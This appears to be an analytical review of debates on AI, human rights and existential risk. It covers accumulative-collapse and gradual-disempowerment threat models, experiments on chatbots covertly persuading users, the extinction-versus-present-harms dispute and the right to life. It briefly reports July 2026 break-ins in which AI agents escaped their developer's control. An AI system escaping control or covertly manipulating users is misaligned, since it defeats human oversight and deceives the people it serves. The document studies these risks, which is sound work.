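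Democracies have adopted the kind of mass surveillance once associated with dictatorships. People censor themselves because somebody might be watching, and they stop trusting the institutions that watch them.

The economy is unstable too. Nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and few new ones have replaced them. The richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technologies and currencies, and trading programs react to one another so fast that they magnify market swings. By this time governments and companies routinely violate people's privacy and single out some groups for suspicion, which deepens inequalities and discourages dissent.

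Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to believe officials or each other, so governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and each government is too busy with its own crisis to help organise a global response.

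This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. Most of its ingredients exist today on a smaller scale and could plausibly make each other worse. The last step is the weakest. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Greater connection explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why nobody could ever rebuild. In the COVID-19 example, the world economy shrank in 2020 but was growing again in 2021.

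The story also connects only some rights harms to human survival, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. The hospital algorithm that passed over sick Black patients did serious harm, but it's hard to see how it made the world less able to survive a blackout. Mass surveillance and disinformation are more plausible candidates because they damage a society's ability to notice and correct its mistakes.

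### AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that present-day AI can make other existential catastrophes more likely. Ord calls anything that does this, or that weakens humanity's ability to respond, an existential risk factor. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave most people alive but drive the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

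Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several routes of this kind:

- An AI arms race between two nuclear powers could turn into a military confrontation and make a first strike more likely.
- In a pandemic, people have to accept measures such as quarantine and vaccination, and false claims on social media can persuade them not to.
- Disinformation can also delay action on climate change.
- Competition could push developers of very capable AI to skip safety work.

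They also count the emissions from training AI, citing an estimate of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one language model. People emit tens of billions of tonnes each year, so this route looks much weaker than the others.

A risk factor matters more when the risk it multiplies is larger. Ord roughly estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next hundred years, and a 1 in 30 chance from an engineered pandemic. If AI doubled both risks, it would add 0.1 percentage points through nuclear war and 3.3 through pandemics.

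Nobody knows whether AI raises these risks on balance. It may also help scientists design vaccines or detect an outbreak early, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they do not aim to weigh such benefits against the harms. They do make a good case, though, that AI *can* raise other existential risks without a superintelligence.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that might happen without a shock. They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another reason is that these systems have always needed people. A government depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company depends on workers, so neither can ignore them for long.

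If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. People without wages have less influence over what companies produce. If AI also makes most of what people read and watch, ideas that suit neither their interests nor their tastes may spread. Losses in one area then cause losses in others, for example when companies enriched by automation use their money to change the law in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose the ability to influence their own future, and eventually even the ability to secure what they need to live.

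Rights harms could build up into an existential catastrophe without any machine rebelling. Each company that replaces a worker with AI could be acting sensibly, and its customers might be delighted.

The argument depends on AI being able to do nearly all human work, and on voters failing to protect themselves while their votes still count. Democracies already support millions of pensioners whose labour they don't need, partly because pensioners vote. That is some reason to think people can keep their political rights when their work is no longer needed. But these democracies still depend on other people's work, as every state always has.

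Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, groups the accumulative pathway and gradual disempowerment together as a "gradual loss of control", but the two work differently. Suppose AI puts half of a country's workers out of a job. In Kasirzadeh's account, this is dangerous because a poor and angry society may not survive the next crisis. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen would worry if it made the country more likely to start a nuclear war or mishandle a pandemic. For Kulveit and colleagues, the unemployment is itself part of the catastrophe, even if the country is peaceful and nobody goes hungry, because the people in power no longer need everyone else.

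The remedies differ as well. Spare generators and reliable news would help a society through Kasirzadeh's blackout, and arms control would reduce the risk of nuclear war, but none of these measures would give people back their bargaining power.

### A toy model of resilience

A simple calculation with invented numbers can help identify what people disagree about in the accumulative hypothesis. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, the maximum. Each year AI harms remove 12 points and the society recovers 8, a net loss of 4. A shock, such as a long blackout, removes 60 points, and the society collapses if it has none left.

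If the shock comes in the first year, the society has 96 points and is left with 36. If it comes in year nine, the society has 64 and barely survives. In year ten it has 60, and the same shock destroys it. An observer who looked only at the harms in year ten would find them no worse than in any other year.

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Yearly damage and recovery | Resilience after ten years | First year in which a shock of 60 causes collapse |
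|---|---|---|
| Damage 12, recovery 8 | 60 | Year 10 |
| Damage starts at 12 and grows by 1 point a year; recovery 8 | 15 | Year 7 |
| Damage 12; recovery starts at 8 and grows by 1 point a year | 100 | Never |
| Damage 12, recovery 12 | 100 | Never |

The growing damage represents harms that reinforce one another, for example if surveillance silences the journalists who would have exposed the next abuse. The growing recovery represents a society that learns from its mistakes, and in that case resilience never falls below 90.

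Past cases suggest that recovery depends heavily on institutions. Victims of the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals got slow, incomplete redress because courts, reporters and members of parliament could act. In Xinjiang, nobody could make the authorities stop. Counting victims therefore understates the danger of harms that disable these institutions, because such harms also limit recovery.

The model leaves out what happens after a collapse. If the AI harms ended and the survivors still recovered 8 points a year, society would be back at 100 within thirteen years, so the collapse would not be an existential catastrophe. A lasting blackout would also shut down many of the machines that had done the damage. For the collapse to be permanent, recovery would have to fall to zero and stay there, perhaps because almost everyone had died or because a regime prevented any change. Kasirzadeh's scenario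 doesn't show that either would happen, though the wars at its end might lead to one of them.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. overlook how people would react. In both accounts, according to Jedlička, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and welfare systems.

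People may react before the most capable AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect machines to surpass them. If enough people believe such machines are coming, they might force governments to restrict AI, and the machines might never be built.

The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of the accumulative pathway zigzags to allow for temporary recoveries, and she asks how to recognise when stabilising forces can no longer contain the damage. But Jedlička is right that she doesn't explain why those forces would fail. In the toy model, she in effect assumes that recovery stays below damage, which is the point in dispute.

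But resistance does not always work. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread. The screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, later strikers will have less bargaining power, and a government with automated police and soldiers will have less to fear from a revolt. Opposition would then be most effective early, while employers and armies still depend on people.

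A campaign that produces better laws can help a society recover, but a civil war over AI might be the shock that destroys it. Jedlička accepts that upheavals could be violent, that a failed one might entrench the people in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before anyone revolted. The critique therefore gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but not that the future is safe.

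### Testing one link: persuasion

Researchers have run large experiments on manipulation, the first step in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and AI is very persuasive when people agree to a conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament in 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics and prepared in advance. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. Its advantage seems to come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

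*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. But participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss the topic. Outside a study, people can ignore a chatbot that starts talking about politics, or stop using it.

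In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to it. They built their own chatbot and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups. For one group, the chatbot spent the next eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

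The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Adjusting for the people who never encountered it roughly doubled the effect, to 0.068, but this was still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark about basic income is probably also less convincing than a sustained argument.

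These results are evidence against one simple version of accumulation, in which a chatbot slowly changes users' minds without their noticing. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them were no more persuaded than others. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it, which is the kind of stabilising reaction that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios.

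The experiment may overstate or understate how much a company could sway opinion with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so a company might achieve even less on abortion or in a presidential election. But they gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years in Kasirzadeh's story. Even a real 1-point shift could decide a close election.

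*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can now use highly persuasive models, yet there is no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale outside studies. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also argues that this ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction matters for Kasirzadeh's scenario because fake videos could make people distrust all evidence without persuading them of anything in particular, an effect that none of these experiments tested.

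Harm of this sort would be hard to detect. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each sympathetic reply might pass a safety test, while together they make the person more suspicious and isolated. It would also be hard to tell whether the assistant caused the isolation or the person turned to it because they were already isolated. Li and colleagues want researchers to follow users over time, and they warn that failing to see a harm is not evidence either way about whether it exists.

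### Labour's share and democratic decline

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers should receive a shrinking share of income as AI replaces them. They put the share in the United States at about 60 percent for the past century. It has since fallen on at least one official measure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that workers in businesses outside farming received 53.8 percent of what those businesses produced in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947.

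This fits the prediction, but most of the fall since 2000 happened before 2014, years before companies could use chatbots to do office work. Economists have also blamed competition from abroad, weaker unions and the growing dominance of a few large firms. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, since wages can rise while profits rise faster. Workers also still receive more than half of what businesses produce, so they are far from unnecessary.

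Data on democracy have the same problem. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, had by then recorded nineteen consecutive years of global decline. That decline began in 2006, when AI had little to do with politics. Surveillance and disinformation may have made it worse since, but a count of autocracies cannot separate their effect from those of war, inequality or ambitious politicians. The early start of the decline does suggest that many societies were losing some of their ability to correct mistakes before AI had much influence on politics.

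Neither set of figures tests the most important step in the argument about disempowerment, which is that governments would stop serving people once they no longer needed their work. The closest existing comparison is with oil-dependent countries, whose rulers can pay for an army without taxing many workers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally lead to dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

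## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many people who work on AI and human rights would like less discussion of extinction. They argue that attention, money and expertise are limited, so the time a parliament spends on a hypothetical superintelligence leaves less for addressing wrongful arrests or false debts. If this distraction argument is right, joining the two concerns, as Türk does, could hurt the people whose rights AI is already violating. The argument could be right even if the warnings about extinction are accurate, because it is about the effects of those warnings.

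### How the dispute hardened in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, asking AI laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Bristow and colleagues, other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that Brauner and Chan had helped write. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Its first 350 or so signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

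Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman of Amnesty International saw a "brutal double irony" in warnings about the end of civilisation. The people giving the warnings had created the technology, and their companies had the power to make sure it did no harm. Campbell and Kleinman asked the companies to start human rights due diligence at once and to consult marginalised communities while designing their products. Their complaint was more about hypocrisy than distraction, since due diligence covers potential harms as well as actual ones.

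Others said outright that the warnings were a diversion. In June a *Nature* editorial said that doomsday talk encourages nations to race each other and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru, speaking at the digital rights conference RightsCon, called the warnings a tactic of people who were investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems, such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

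*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds a psychological version of the distraction argument, in which the public comes to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. This could happen even if funding were unlimited, because a harm such as a false debt may seem trivial to someone who has just read about extinction.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group has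 a stake in the answer.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm about extinction. That is more plausible than the idea that the alarm attracted the investment, though the warnings may have contributed by making the technology sound powerful and therefore profitable.

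AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that people listen to executives because they are rich and powerful, whatever they talk about. They also point out that many academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement.

There is little evidence either way on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company can fix an embarrassing product and still prefer that legislators discuss future risks instead of present harms.

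The claim that talk of extinction draws legislators away from present harms has the least support. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. A year later he signed a weaker law on catastrophic risks, followed two weeks later by the state's law on companion chatbots.

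Even if all four effects were real, present harms would not necessarily get less attention. Attention to extinction might come at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI, or make people curious about AI's other risks. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce discrimination without reducing existential risk, so a laboratory worried only about extinction might not do it.

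### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological version of this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They ran the experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. They registered their predictions in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

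One group read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact of each would be.

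The table gives the average change in these ratings among people who read the existential headlines, compared with people who read none. A dash means the article reports no result.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
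| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions across the three studies. If the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 tests would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only three of the changes in the table remain statistically significant after the correction: both increases in AI's perceived capability to cause existential catastrophe, and the increase of 0.18 for present harms in Study 1. The existential headlines made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms too.

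The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, as the distraction argument predicts. After the correction, the *P*-value was 0.051, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.05 by too little to dismiss the result. The same question, put to more people in Study 3, produced a small rise that could easily be chance. The unweighted average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is too small to matter much even if it is real.

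The question about impact may also have confused people. In Study 3 they rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, which is odd if they were comparing human extinction with biased software. The capability and likelihood ratings make more sense. On both, people were considerably more worried about present harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

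These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people indifferent to discrimination or lost jobs, at least straight afterwards. They don't show what effect years of such headlines would have. Participants could also rate both dangers as very serious, while a foundation has to divide a limited budget between them. Most critics were worried about the effect on foundations, regulators and legislatures. For this reason, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) treat the effect on institutions as an open question in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

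### Summits and grants

In 2024, Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argued that the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, including the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, overemphasised technical safety and catastrophic risks. They called the result a "visibility gap" between real-world consequences and speculative risks. The summit's programme supports their argument. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth dealt with effects on society such as bias and threats to elections.

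Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting will naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on local air pollution. They also cite a 2023 review in which Grunewald looked for signs that concern about extinction was crowding out other work. Grunewald found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that foundations were still funding organisations that work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than its three earlier grants to the group combined. But the grant came only three months after the extinction statement, and foundations often take longer than that to change their priorities.

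Funding for both causes has since grown, but very unequally. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced that ten American foundations would spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, on AI's effects on areas including work, democracy, education and the arts. Their pooled fund started slowly, with $8 million for a first group of organisations in May 2026 and another $10 million for an open competition, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

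A single grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risk gives far more. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety and security and to building up the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, more than the ten foundations plan to spend in three years.

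The funding gap is real, but it doesn't show that work on extinction risk took money from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so if it weren't worried about AI catastrophe, it might have spent the money on malaria nets rather than on research into biased software. Some of the work it funds, such as better ways to monitor AI models, may also help with present harms.

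Expertise is more likely to be drawn away from present harms, because a computer scientist can take only one full-time job. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that people worried about extinction have been better at recruiting students and at getting sympathetic advisers into influential positions. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those recruits would otherwise have worked on discrimination or surveillance, but given the tenfold difference in funding, some probably would have.

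### Newspapers and parliaments

Extinction did not dominate news coverage of AI's dangers between January 2022 and October 2024. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses an AI model to sort the harms described in 12,385 online articles published in six countries during that period. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 37.3 percent of the American articles, and malicious use in 31.1 percent. The category that includes extinction and loss of control appeared in 20 percent, but it also covers ordinary malfunctions, so the share about extinction must be smaller. Within that category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about unreliable products, and right-leaning ones about dangers such as mass harm or loss of control. The sample excludes articles behind paywalls and those not in English.

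*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, too, opinion writers emphasized short-term risks more after ChatGPT came out and said little about long-term ones. But *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that journalists also began referring more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones they meant. That vagueness could hurt people with a specific grievance, because a minister can promise to deal with "AI risks" and do nothing about the software that cut off their benefits.

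Politicians have also talked more about AI's present effects, at least on work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments. Between 2023 and the first four months of 2026, the share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, and the share of these AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplying the two shows that the share of all speeches that dealt with both AI and work roughly tripled, from 0.19 to 0.57 percent.

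These figures are evidence against the strong version of the distraction argument, in which present harms get less attention than they used to. They don't refute a weaker version, in which present harms would have got even more attention without the talk of extinction. Suppose newspapers ran 100 articles on biased AI before the extinction statement and 150 afterwards. If the popularity of ChatGPT would by itself have raised the number to 200, the talk of extinction prevented 50 articles. Nobody can observe how many articles would have appeared without that talk, and none of this research estimates the number.

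The parliamentary speeches suggest that enthusiasm for AI also competes with present harms for politicians' attention. Of the responses to AI that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were to adopt it faster or invest in it, 21.8 percent to regulate or restrict it, 20.6 percent to train workers, and only 2.3 percent to compensate those who lose out. Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, so we cannot directly compare how much attention each topic takes. But workers who want protection from AI have at least as much reason to resent politicians' enthusiasm for it as to resent their fear of extinction.

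### The British institute that dropped bias

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, largely because of fears about weapons and loss of control. According to Meyer (2025), the institute also focused partly on social risks, such as spreading misinformation and perpetuating bias. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wrote in a letter (UK Parliament, 2025) that it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

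The government denied that much had changed. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said the new name better reflected priorities the staff had always had. According to Fortune, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

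The government built an institution around catastrophic dangers, gave discrimination a minor place in its work and later dropped it. The distraction argument predicts this outcome, but fear of extinction does not seem to have been the reason for it. Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy" while protecting the country from criminals and enemies, and his list also includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research organisation critical of the industry, objected to the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory and did not mention excessive concern with superintelligence. The government dropped both discrimination and the word "safety" in favour of national security and economic growth.

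### Who profits from the warnings

Some critics care less about where attention goes than about who gains from it. Bristow and colleagues collect several ways in which talk of existential risk can help an AI company:

- It makes the product sound powerful, which attracts customers and investors.
- It makes a job at the company sound important, which helps with recruitment.
- It can lead to expensive rules that large companies can afford and small competitors cannot.
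- It lets a company call for regulation of future systems while avoiding questions about copyright, surveillance and low pay.

OpenAI gave critics some grounds for the last suspicion. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. The following month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act so that general-purpose models would not automatically count as high-risk.

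The usual reply is that a motive does not make a warning false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. The reply is right, although executives' motives would be a good reason to discount their word if it were the only evidence for existential risk. But Hugging Face, not OpenAI, was the first to announce that someone had broken into its systems, and researchers with no shares in an AI company can examine the argument about misalignment for themselves. Some people have also made sacrifices to issue warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

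Companies' interests also differ. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed, which is hard to explain if such rules suit the biggest companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was then letting anyone download its models for free, and rules against catastrophic misuse would have threatened that policy. Clegg's reassurance therefore suited Meta, so anyone who distrusts Altman's warnings because they suit OpenAI has the same reason to distrust Clegg.

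Some critics make a more modest request. According to Bristow and colleagues, they want people who worry about extinction to acknowledge that talking about it benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Campaigners can grant this more easily because they can still warn about extinction, perhaps while also asking what the same companies are doing about copyright and surveillance.

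### Whether present harms crowd out extinction

People who fear extinction have the opposite complaint. They worry that dealing only with biased algorithms would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and that critics dismiss the danger with jokes about "spicy autocorrect" instead of arguments. Present harms could draw attention away from extinction because newspapers report what has already happened and politicians want results before the next election. Present harms also have victims who can sue or give evidence to parliament, while a catastrophe that may never happen has none.

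*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this concern, although it comes from campaigners who want to reduce catastrophic risks. They concluded that talking about extinction is a poor way to do that. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Because they had to choose, participants could not call everything important, as they can with ratings.

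Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages per theme is a small sample. One odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a better line about extinction might have raised that theme's. The test also measured which messages people found compelling, not whether they then signed a petition or wrote to a politician.

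People who are unmoved by a message may still worry about its subject. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they worry about losing control of AI. Similar shares worried about its effects on relationships (60 percent) and jobs (57 percent) in a June 2025 survey of roughly 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People seem to worry about loss of control when a pollster brings it up, but find it hard to connect with their own lives. Respondents to the June 2025 survey ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health.

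Online searches follow a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement and after the Bletchley summit. Hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine. His family's lawsuit apparently did more than the experts' warning to interest the public in regulating AI.

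Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, in the hope that public pressure will produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. If campaigners follow this advice, their fear of extinction will bring more attention to some present harms, the reverse of what the critics predicted in 2023. This strategy may do little about harms that few voters expect to suffer, such as face recognition that misidentifies Black men. It may also fail to reduce catastrophic risks, because a parent who signs a petition about chatbots has not asked anyone to limit the training of frontier AI. All this research predates the break-ins of July 2026, which gave the public its first concrete story about AI agents escaping their developer's control. Messages about loss of control might therefore work better now.

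## Does the right to life oblige states to guard against extinction?

Most states have promised by treaty to protect human life. If that promise covers the risk of extinction from AI, they have a legal duty to regulate frontier AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it does. All three teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Druzin signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

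### The Covenant and General Comment 36

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily and requires them to protect it by law. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, monitors how states apply the Covenant. (It is separate from the Human Rights Council, which Türk addressed.) In 2018 the Committee adopted its current interpretation of Article 6, *General comment No. 36*. Unlike the Covenant, general comments do not bind states, but courts often rely on them.

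The Committee wrote that states must protect people from "all reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies, and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The duty is one of due diligence, so states must take reasonable measures but need not accept a disproportionate burden.

The Committee has long applied the right to life to dangers on a huge scale. In a 1984 comment, reprinted in its *General Comments and Recommendations*, it counted nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to that right. In 2018 it added that states must keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups, and that nobody should develop autonomous weapons without first establishing that using them would be lawful. A government that knowingly let a company sell a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen would probably already be violating the right to life.

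Loss of control is a harder case, because the general comment does not mention it. Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. The Committee endorsed a "precautionary approach", but only in a paragraph about the environment. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and therefore covers AI, though they accept that lawyers still dispute its exact content.

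They also cite the Committee's 2022 decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* to show that a threat need not be imminent. Islanders in the Torres Strait had complained that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas, which might make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered a threat that far ahead, but found no violation of the right to life because Australia still had time to protect or relocate the islanders. It ruled for them instead on their rights to home life and culture. A government accused of neglecting AI could likewise reply that it still has time.

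Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the right to life does not cover every existential catastrophe. If people survived but lost all influence over their governments, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, they would have a better claim under the Covenant's right to vote and take part in public affairs.

### The European Court on risk

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 members of the Council of Europe, has worked out these duties in more detail. In *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher fixated on a pupil had wounded the boy and killed his father after months of warning signs. The Court held that the police must act if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person, but that this duty must not place an impossible burden on them. It found that the police had not broken the duty in this case.

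English judges have treated this as a very high threshold, according to Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022). In *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?* (2022), Briggs found that British and European judges call the right to life fundamental but apply the duty to protect life inconsistently.

The *Osman* test is poorly suited to the risk of extinction. It required the police to act only if a known person was in immediate danger, and it doesn't clearly account for how many people might die. Under this test, a warning that AI may kill eight billion people on some unknown date could count for less than a warning that a man will shoot his neighbour tonight.

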